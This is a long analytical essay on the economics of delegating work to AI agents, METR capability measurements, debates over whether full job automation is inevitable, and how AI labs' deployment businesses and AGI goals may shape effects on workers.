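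OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates from its own research work that can stand in for *p*. Estimated success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. For a six-hour task with an hour of checking and the same small running cost, the break-even rate is 18%, so on these assumptions delegation would have lost time in March and saved about an hour per task in October.

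Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Agents can also be expensive to run. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Researchers told the company that they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells the agents, but the answers suggest how strong demand for them can be.

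### How fast the success rate has risen

METR tries to measure how *p* depends on *h*. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks and runs each model on each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of writing custom code for Nvidia chips to handle trade executions without losing any of the program's functions, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

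METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in 2026. At the 50% horizon *p* is 0.5 by definition, so delegation saves time on average if running and checking together take less than half the length of the task. That leaves 30 minutes for a task at the older model's horizon and at least eight hours for one at the newer model's. The older model would probably fail at a four-hour task, which is well within the newer model's reach.

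METR warns against reading these numbers too exactly and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in spring 2026. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so few were hard enough for the strongest models to fail. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR researcher, shows that the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. Correcting a single mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

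METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and used longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, adds that progress is weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. On such tasks *p* is close to zero for now, and checking the results also takes an expert's time.

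AI systems also do worse on real work than on the tests. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR's original paper lists 16 kinds of "messiness" that lower performance, including mistakes that nobody can undo and success that is hard to measure. These hinder AI systems more than they hinder people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with company data. He estimates that, at a success rate of 80%, AI can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and nine minutes inside Google. The benchmark figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate is four hours.

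Naam gives part of the explanation himself. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The last row of the table above shows this case, where a four-hour task takes a specialist 24 minutes and delegating it isn't worthwhile even with a perfect AI. Delegation should therefore spread first among people without the relevant expertise and employers who would rather not pay for it.

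Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do months of work unattended. It weakens the case for growing delegation much less, because the formula doesn't require 80% success. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks can be worth using if someone competent checks its work.

More capable AI hasn't yet led the labs to delegate most of their research to it, however. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that the autonomous share would soon grow. The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its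 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

So the argument from delegation still holds for tasks whose results a person can check easily. A lab can't keep people from delegating those tasks just by preferring that they didn't. How much other work the argument applies to depends on progress that has not yet appeared in METR's newest tests.

### Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable

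Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that the choice between agents that automate whole jobs and tools that assist workers is a false one. They accept that AI will augment workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited. In the long run, they expect systems that fully substitute for people to be so much more competitive that someone will certainly build them. In their view, the only choice left is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

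Barnett and colleagues first argue from the history of invention that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and monumental buildings.

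They accept that governments have held back some technologies. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. Human cloning is a harder case for them, but they answer that it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

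Barnett and colleagues make the economic part of the argument by comparing two ways to clean rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people cleaning. If a robot can do the whole job, a company can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms without hiring anyone. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

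The example shows that automation scales better, but it leaves out price. A thousand robots are worth building only if each cleans a room for less than a person with a good vacuum cleaner would charge, which depends on the robot's cost, the local wage and the taxes on each. Barnett and colleagues rely on the premise that machines can in principle do any task, but a machine that can do a task may not do it more cheaply than a person. If machines eventually do every task more cheaply than people, employers will be under strong and lasting pressure to automate, and it's hard to see what a lab could do about it alone. That conditional claim seems right, but the essay gives little reason to think the condition will be met soon.

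### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago answers the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. The title compares the essay's outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models for individual people, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Mechanize's founders do.

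Drago disputes the claim that societies converge on the same inventions. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them widely for transport, and that the Maya built wide paved roads but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that handcarts need no animals and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded but did not harness. He may be wrong about the cause, but people who knew the same device still used it differently under different conditions. The disagreement about AI and work is mostly about how conditions change the use of the same technology.

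He also thinks Mechanize's position cannot be tested. If a society gives up a technology, defenders of the position can always answer that the technology did not offer a decisive advantage or that it will arrive later. This is a fair criticism of the historical argument, but less so of the economic one, since employers will find out whether automated work is cheaper.

Drago's main positive example is renewable energy. Investors and governments paid for wind and solar power when neither could compete with fossil fuels, and costs fell as production grew. He hopes that tools for augmenting workers will follow the same path, because individual customers outnumber companies that want to automate, and they give developers faster feedback. The comparison is weak because a solar panel competes with a coal plant by producing the same electricity for less, while the cost of an assisted worker always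 includes the worker's wage, however cheap the assistant becomes. Assisted workers can still win on quality, trust or local knowledge that a general model lacks, but falling software prices help their automated rivals just as much.

Drago is more persuasive on the role of choice in AI's own history. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and Google published the research behind today's language models, a decision Drago considers bad for its profits. AI still depends on a small number of researchers, and Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars. Drago suspects that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable partly because it needs such people to join. Mechanize's founders can reply that they want to hasten an outcome that would come anyway, but then they accept that its date can change.

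Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees with Mechanize that technology largely determines how societies work, but objects that an inevitable change can still happen in better or worse ways. Keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. On this view, speeding up automation gives societies less time to prepare, and Mechanize needs to justify doing so.

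### Timing and proportions

Barnett and colleagues concede much of this, since they allow that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. Their best example is nuclear weapons. Nobody prevented the invention of these weapons, but governments have since had a great deal of influence over how many exist and what happens to them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, the world's stockpile is far smaller than at its Cold War peak, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

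The essay gives no date for full automation. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. That forecast is about wages, which depend on more than automation, but over a range of decades several generations of workers could fare quite differently.

The arithmetic of delegation does not fix the proportions either. Research by the labs raises *p*, but other people set much of the rest. A lab sets the price of running the model, regulators and professional bodies can require someone to check a result, and courts can decide who pays for an error. In the table above, a rule requiring three hours of checking raises the break-even rate from 15% to 78%. But on tasks where the AI is reliable, such a rule makes people spend hours checking work that was already right.

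Delay may also change the long-run outcome. Drago suggests that companies have most reason to build tools for workers while workers still earn enough to buy them. If automation reduces many people's incomes first, that market may shrink, and the cost advantages of scale would go to automation. He offers no evidence on how large the effect would be. If it is real, whether tools for workers arrive before automation partly determines how much work people keep.

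A single lab has less control over the timing of automation than an industry or a government. If it raised its prices or refused certain customers, they could switch to a rival or an open-weight model, so the lab would delay automation by roughly the time the switch took.

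## The view that a lab can steer some of its customers

Some lab leaders accept that an unhappy customer can switch to a rival, but still claim a little influence over how customers use AI. Amodei makes the claim most clearly, in a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Kahn (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. He distinguishes "cost savings", doing the same thing with fewer people, from "innovation", doing more with the same number of people. He thinks any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers of each kind, but hopes to steer companies towards innovation "when possible".

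### Why there might be room to steer

Amodei's reason is that traditional companies are inefficient, which makes their adoption of AI "very path dependent". Suppose an insurer's first AI project lets its claims staff take on complicated cases that the company used to turn away. The insurer trains people and sets budgets for the new work, so anyone who later proposes cutting the team has to argue for giving up work that already earns money. If the first project had been to shrink the team, the experienced staff would have left before anyone thought of taking on the complicated cases. An adviser who is present when the insurer picks its first project might therefore have a lasting effect.

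Path dependence can also harm workers. As Vincent argued, once a company has redesigned its workflow around an assistant, it may find it easier to remove the people.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes Amodei's remark that all his proposed measures are ways to buy time, and agrees that they mostly buy only a little. He thinks protecting jobs permanently would require explicit restrictions on AI, an idea he doesn't love. Amodei's own forecasts leave little time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and possibly to be more capable than everyone in one or two.

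Amodei returned to the subject in May 2026 at a New York briefing with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He said companies can do the same thing with less, which leads to layoffs, or they can do more with the same resources, "but that requires creativity". He also suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that Amodei then weakened the comparison by saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. Lichtenberg wonders whether Amodei had changed his mind because of the evidence or had found optimism more useful while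 Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

In January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "actively thinking about" steering customers. By June he was describing it as something the company already did, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it "always does as much as it can" to help customers find new uses and new revenue for their existing workforce. But he sees "a decent possibility" that AI will cause lasting job loss despite these efforts, because it reproduces human cognition so broadly. In a footnote he adds that the pace of change may overwhelm the Jevons effect.

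### One hundred support workers

How much room a lab has depends partly on the customer's market. Consider a contractor that employs 100 people to answer support questions for other companies. AI makes each of them 1.5 times as productive, and the contractor cuts its price in step, to two-thirds of the old level. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly clients respond to a lower price. Clients then want 1.5^*e* times as much support, and each worker handles 1.5 times as much, so the number of workers needed is

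100 × 1.5^*e* ÷ 1.5 = 100 × 1.5^(*e* − 1).

| How strongly demand responds (*e*) | Support wanted (before = 100) | Workers needed | Workers needed if the price falls half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 | 73 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 225 | 150 | 96 |

The contractor hires if *e* is above 1, as in the Jevons paradox, and needs fewer people if *e* is below 1, whatever its intentions. The lab controls neither *e* nor how much of the saving the contractor passes on. The last column shows that a contractor that keeps half the saving needs slightly fewer people even when demand responds strongly. The formula leaves out the cost of the AI and holds pay and the quality of support constant.

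A company with its own support team is in a different position, because its customers are buying something else, such as shoes. If support makes up 5% of the price of the shoes, cutting the cost of support by a third lowers that price by less than 2%. Even with an *e* of 2 for shoes, sales rise by about 3%, and the company needs only 69 of its 100 support workers. The effect on workers then depends almost entirely on whether its managers find other work for the remaining 31.

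A lab's advice could matter here. The support workers might phone new customers to help them choose a size, or answer questions in languages the company never covered. To keep all 100 employed, the managers would need to find about 45% more work for the team than the shoe sales bring in. The contractor with an *e* of 0.5 would need about 22% more work than its lower price attracts. Those are demanding targets, though a resourceful company might reach them.

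Better AI makes the targets harder to reach. With Amodei's tenfold gain in productivity, the contractor with an *e* of 0.5 needs only 32 workers, and its managers would have to more than triple the work to keep the rest. With the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among support workers, it needs 93, a reduction that ordinary staff turnover could cover. So a lab can steer customers with weak demand most easily while AI's effect on productivity is still modest.

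However, a lab can choose where to sell, and *e* differs between markets. Many people who need a lawyer cannot afford one, so cheaper legal work might bring in many new clients, while few people want more payroll processing. A lab that concentrated on markets with unmet demand would be associated with more hiring without persuading any customer to behave differently. The gains might still not go to workers. Lichtenberg notes that more demand for legal services is good for the partners of large law firms but not for first-year associates whose document review AI has taken over.

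### What the labs say they want

Anthropic's rivals also say they want AI to serve people, though they mean different things by it. Altman and Pachocki write in OpenAI's June 2026 plan that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". They expect deciding what is worth doing to be a key human role in the long run, and they want people to set direction, make trade-offs and apply judgement, which describes a manager's job better than a support worker's.

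The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasts the first goal of OpenAI's plan, an automated AI researcher working alongside staff, with the company's October 2025 aim of a fully autonomous system by March 2028. The article leaves open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. The plan also aims to give everyone a personal AGI and to accelerate the economy while sharing the gains widely.

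Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used similar language in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence". He wanted people to direct the technology at their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that would use it centrally to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works within limits, tends to specialise and is not highly autonomous. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, said it wanted to build systems that work with people, not only fully autonomous ones.

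Murati's company comes closest to promising augmentation, since its aim is about how a person and a system share the work. Suleyman's limits on autonomy would also make it harder to run a system unattended. Zuckerberg and Altman are mainly talking about who gets to use the AI. A support worker could have an excellent personal AGI at home and still lose her job to the AGI her employer uses.

We may learn more from where a lab's income comes from than from its stated aims. When ChatGPT had about 820 million users, more than 70% of conversations were personal rather than for work, according to a commentary published by AEI. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch*, business customers brought in 40% of OpenAI's revenue by spring 2026, and the company expected that share to reach half by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore has a growing reason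 to build what employers want.

### Advice, sales and prices

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* listed what the company does to encourage customers to keep their staff. Anthropic offers training along with the technology and encourages uses that build workers' abilities. It also gives customers tools to measure how fluent their workers are becoming with AI, and tries to design products that make users more capable, not only faster.

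Anthropic also advises companies to decide in advance what they will do with the time AI saves, "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions", and to redesign junior jobs around AI. This is sensible, because a manager who finds 20 hours a week of spare capacity and has no plan for it will probably see a chance to save money. But nothing obliges a customer to follow the advice, and a company whose staff are very fluent in AI may need fewer of them. In Anthropic's own November 2025 data, automated use dominated the API, which mostly carries business traffic. This shows that businesses were mostly buying automation, but it doesn't prove that the advice fails, because automating a task need not remove a job.

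Sales staff might have more influence than advisers, because they decide which customers get attention. A lab could pay them more for signing a hospital that wants to see more patients than for signing a call centre that wants to close a site. But the lab would lose some income, and the call centre could buy from another supplier.

Charging by the seat, meaning per user, gives a lab some reason to want its customers to keep their workers. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise, its main product for large companies, this way, so it can lose a licence fee when a customer dismisses a user. On the API, customers pay for the amount of work the model does, so the lab loses nothing if software replaces the person who used to read the replies, and it may gain. The incentive from per-seat pricing weakens as customers move from chat windows to agents, because one person can set many agents to work.

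Labs also use discounts to win business. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI announced credits and joint engineering support to help eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deploy AI. A lab could offer such credits only for projects that create a new service, but it would have to trust customers to describe their projects honestly.

### Engineers inside the customer's company

The labs' own deployment businesses give them their best opportunity to steer. On 11 May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators. DeployCo, which OpenAI majority-owns and controls, sends engineers to work inside a customer's organisation. They look for where AI could create the most value, choose a few workflows with the customer's managers and teams, then build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the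 customer's data and tools. With its second acquisition, in July, DeployCo had hundreds of these engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

A week before DeployCo's launch, Anthropic announced a similar company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* puts the Anthropic venture's value at $1.5 billion. The venture serves mid-sized businesses, such as community banks and regional health systems, that cannot build AI systems themselves.

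These engineers help to decide which work a company redesigns first. According to Amodei's argument about path dependence, this is where an outsider could make a difference. The engineers also influence more than one customer. DeployCo's technology chief, Arnaud Fournier, told The Decoder, in *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, that they take lessons from customers back to OpenAI's product and research teams. If most of them worked on unattended systems, OpenAI would learn most about the weaknesses of those systems.

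The engineers may not steer customers towards innovation. OpenAI says that successful deployment is "about empowering people and teams to do more", but the customer's leadership helps choose the workflows, and the investors have interests too. DeployCo's backers sponsor more than 2,000 businesses that could become customers, and OpenAI praises its private equity partners' experience with "operating transformation". Private equity firms buy companies to sell them at a profit, which they can do by growing the company or cutting its costs. Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Enterprise AI Deployment Venture* (2026) reports that the investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5% a year for five years. If the guarantee covers the whole $4 billion, it is about $700 million a year. An obligation of that size favours projects that pay off quickly, and a smaller wage bill is usually easier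 to show than revenue from a service that doesn't exist yet.

DeployCo was still choosing its first customers even after its July acquisition, according to Zhao Ying of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, who draws on the Wall Street Journal, so the nearest evidence is earlier work by Tomoro and by OpenAI's own engineers. Tomoro, the consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy when DeployCo launched, had built a support agent for the games company Supercell in twelve weeks. Tomoro says the agent cut the cost of resolving a support request by about 90%, but according to Tech Times, nobody has independently verified this. This looks like cost saving, although the agent serves 110 million players and some of them may be getting help that Supercell would never have paid a person to give.

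At the Spanish bank BBVA, an engineer from OpenAI's customer programme helped a team that had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. Zhao reports that the engineer proposed adding AI agents to check other agents' output, and that accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. It isn't clear from this gain whether BBVA will lend to more customers or employ fewer credit analysts.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, though a hypothetical one. Clinicians at a group of medical practices work with engineers to design tools for documentation, medical coding and insurance approvals, so that they can spend more time with patients. The tools would augment the clinicians' work, but they could also replace the people many practices employ only to do coding or approvals.

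Even if every engineer steered customers well, together they could reach only a small part of the market. Zhao reports that one to five engineers usually work with a customer for a few months to several years. If 300 engineers worked in teams of three, they could serve about 100 customers at a time, while more than a million businesses have adopted OpenAI's products. Those 100 may be very large employers, and other businesses may copy them, but the rest decide how to use AI without working with an OpenAI engineer.

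### Promises that someone could check

Vincent complained that few firm commitments stand behind the talk of augmentation, and the labs' statements since then mostly bear him out.

| Statement | What an outsider could check | Would it concern customers' workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will put $200 million into research on public policies for the labour market | Whether it spends the money and publishes the results | Indirectly |
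| Anthropic will spend $150 million on a fellowship for people early in their careers | How many fellows it takes on | No |
| Anthropic will publish possible "pathways" for its own employees as AI takes over their work | Whether it publishes them | No |
| Anthropic does as much as it can to help customers do more with their existing workforce | Nothing without data from customers | Yes |
| OpenAI wants deployment to empower people and teams to do more | Nothing without data from customers | Yes |

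The first two commitments come from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's proposals and has the same title as Amodei's essay. Fortune (2026) found "scant details" about the $200 million when Anthropic announced it. Neither sum pays for steering customers, though both are large. OpenAI promises DeployCo's customers "measurable results" but doesn't say whether anyone will measure what happens to their staff.

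Anthropic writes that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response that holds companies to the same standard. It asks for rules requiring labs, itself included, to report on how customers deploy AI and how this affects workers. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast companies replace people. These would apply to all companies, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market".

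A lab could make a more specific promise without waiting for a law. Anthropic's services company could ask each client to write down, before work begins, what it will do with the time the AI saves, and publish a yearly count of how many clients kept to their plans. Anthropic already reports on its voluntary safety and security commitments on its Transparency Hub website. Clients might object, since few want to publicise layoffs, but the count would not name them.

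Such a count would still be weak evidence that the lab had changed anything, because companies that want to grow are more likely to hire advisers who talk about growth. A better test would offer the growth-oriented advice to a random half of new clients and compare employment in the two groups two years later. The $200 million fund is meant to pay for research trials of public policies, and Anthropic could run a similar trial on its own sales advice.

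## Whether the AGI goal changes what gets built

An engineer sent by a lab to a customer can offer only what the lab has built. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the ideology favouring AGI influences what labs build. The main alternative is that labs build whatever customers will pay most for, and would do so even if they weren't pursuing AGI. We can't observe the last ten years without the AGI goal, and every frontier lab has some version of it, so the evidence has to come from particular choices the labs have made.

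### Before there were customers

The AGI goal probably mattered most at the start. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019, the two companies described their partnership as a way to build AGI. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the first general-purpose model it sold, in 2020, when it had hardly any income, and released ChatGPT only in November 2022. A company that had to justify each project by its likely sales would have found those years of spending hard to defend.

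General-purpose language models would probably have appeared anyway. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Google soon used a related model to improve its search results. Neither project depended on the goal of building AGI. Pursuing AGI may well have brought large general models forward by some years, though nobody can say how many.

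The labs now have large incomes, and it is less clear that the goal still changes what they do.

### Automating AI research

The strongest evidence that the AGI goal changes what gets built is labs' effort to automate their own work. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI systems working at a research intern's level by September 2026 and doing more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called such a system the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI has made this its "North Star" and is combining its work on reasoning, agents and the inner workings of models to achieve it.

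OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target, a research intern, which it defines as AI that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. According to the same announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. Fortune (2026) reports that the system planned for 2028 would set its own research questions.

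Anthropic published a different measure later that month. It rated its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

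Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models as the raters, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index is therefore Anthropic's own estimate of how its staff work, made with the models whose progress it measures. METR's outside assessment also found faster progress, though its estimate is uncertain. According to Infobae, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on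 its own.

A lab that wanted AGI above everything else would use its AI to build better AI, but so would a lab that only wanted to beat its competitors. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that the computing power it uses internally is "further strengthening our leadership position", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the original filing and concludes that using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it.

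A company that believes AI can soon automate research can act on that forecast purely for profit. But few companies would have made the forecast, or staked so much on it, unless their leaders had spent years expecting AGI. So the goal of AGI still matters even when companies give investors commercial reasons.

Training agents to do AI research could also affect workers in other fields. Agents that run experiments for days need to be able to work unattended, a skill that assistants mostly don't need. If labs put most of their effort into research agents, models may improve faster at working unattended than at working with people. This is the most plausible way for the AGI goal to favour automation, but it depends on the skills carrying over from AI research to jobs such as handling insurance claims. METR's findings on work that needs judgement suggest that they carry over unevenly.

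### Coding as a product

Most of the work in automating AI research is programming, which many customers also pay for. Anthropic matches conversations on its services to occupations, and "computer and mathematical" work, mostly coding, has been the largest group since the company's first report, when its share was 37.2% (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* gives the September 2025 figures, a later summary gives the November figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the most recent ones in March.

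| Report or sample | Share of conversations on the chat service | Share of API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Report of February 2025 | 37% | – |
| Report of September 2025 | 36% | 44% |
| Sample of November 2025 | About a third | About half |
| Sample of February 2026 | 35% | Higher again |

These are shares of use, which may differ from shares of revenue. The API figures probably overstate coding a little, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits one job into many small requests and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. Claude is also unusually popular with programmers, whereas most ChatGPT conversations were personal.

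Demand for coding agents is nonetheless strong. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The company's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The article also considers whether demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation.

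There are good reasons for this demand that have nothing to do with AGI. Coding results are easy to check, which helps both the labs training the models and the people using them. Programmers are well paid, so saving an hour of their time is worth a lot. Labs also employ many programmers, who can test a coding agent on their own work every day, while few of those programmers have worked on a hospital ward.

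Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of its own product. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay, since April 2026. Its researchers use largely the same coding tool it sells to other programmers, so a lab would build Claude Code whether it was pursuing revenue or AGI.

### When the two motives lead to different choices

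Suppose a lab has enough engineers and chips for only one of two projects, a better coding agent or a tool for hospital nurses. Let *A* be the profit from selling the coding agent, and *B* the commercial value of the faster research that it makes possible. Let *G* be any further value that the lab's leaders put on reaching AGI sooner. The nurses' tool would earn a profit of *N* and do nothing for AI research. A lab that only wants money builds the coding agent if *A* + *B* > *N*. A lab that also wants AGI builds it if *A* + *B* + *G* > *N*. The two labs choose differently only when

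*A* + *B* < *N* < *A* + *B* + *G*.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* 4 and *G* 5, in billions of dollars. If the nurses' tool is worth 12, both labs build the coding agent. If it is worth 20, both build the nurses' tool. The AGI goal leads a lab to build the coding agent instead of the nurses' tool only if the tool is worth between 14 and 19.

So a lab's choice of coding over health care is evidence of its motives only if health care would have earned more. The goal also makes no difference to a lab that has the resources for both projects, but at present labs have to choose. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies are short of processing power for research and for their products. In practice, *B* and *G* are hard to separate, because a manager who expects AGI within a few years will also put a high commercial value on faster research.

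Sora, OpenAI's app for generating short videos, is the best-documented case of a lab dropping a product to concentrate its effort. OpenAI launched it in September 2025, and it reached the top of Apple's App Store. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app and its API. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

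Financial reasons are enough to explain why OpenAI closed Sora. *Why Sora failed*, from the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that generating videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day, or about $5.4 billion a year, while monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. These are outside estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong for Sora to look like a good business. The app had also drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright, which was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares. In the example's terms, Sora was probably worth less than *A* + *B*, so a lab with no interest in AGI would have closed it too.

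OpenAI kept Sora's research team. It told CNN that the team would go on studying "world simulation" to advance robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). That research has few customers yet, so it fits the AGI goal better than the closure does, though robots that do physical work could become a very large business. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that Simo's title changed from head of applications to "AGI Deployment". OpenAI is still testing adverts in ChatGPT, so it has not given up on revenue, but it may want the revenue to pay for AGI.

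Closing Sora took little away from workers, because software that makes videos is at least as likely to displace camera crews as to help them. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI dropped a tool for nurses or electricians, but the news wouldn't cover a project that a lab never started.

### Tests that compare AI with people

The tests labs use to judge whether a new model is better than the last may also influence what they improve. Many prominent tests have the AI work alone and compare the result with what a person can do.

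GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, comes close to testing models against the charter's definition of AGI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The model receives the instructions and any reference files and gets one attempt to produce the document, spreadsheet or design. Another expert then compares its work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work or calls a tie. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

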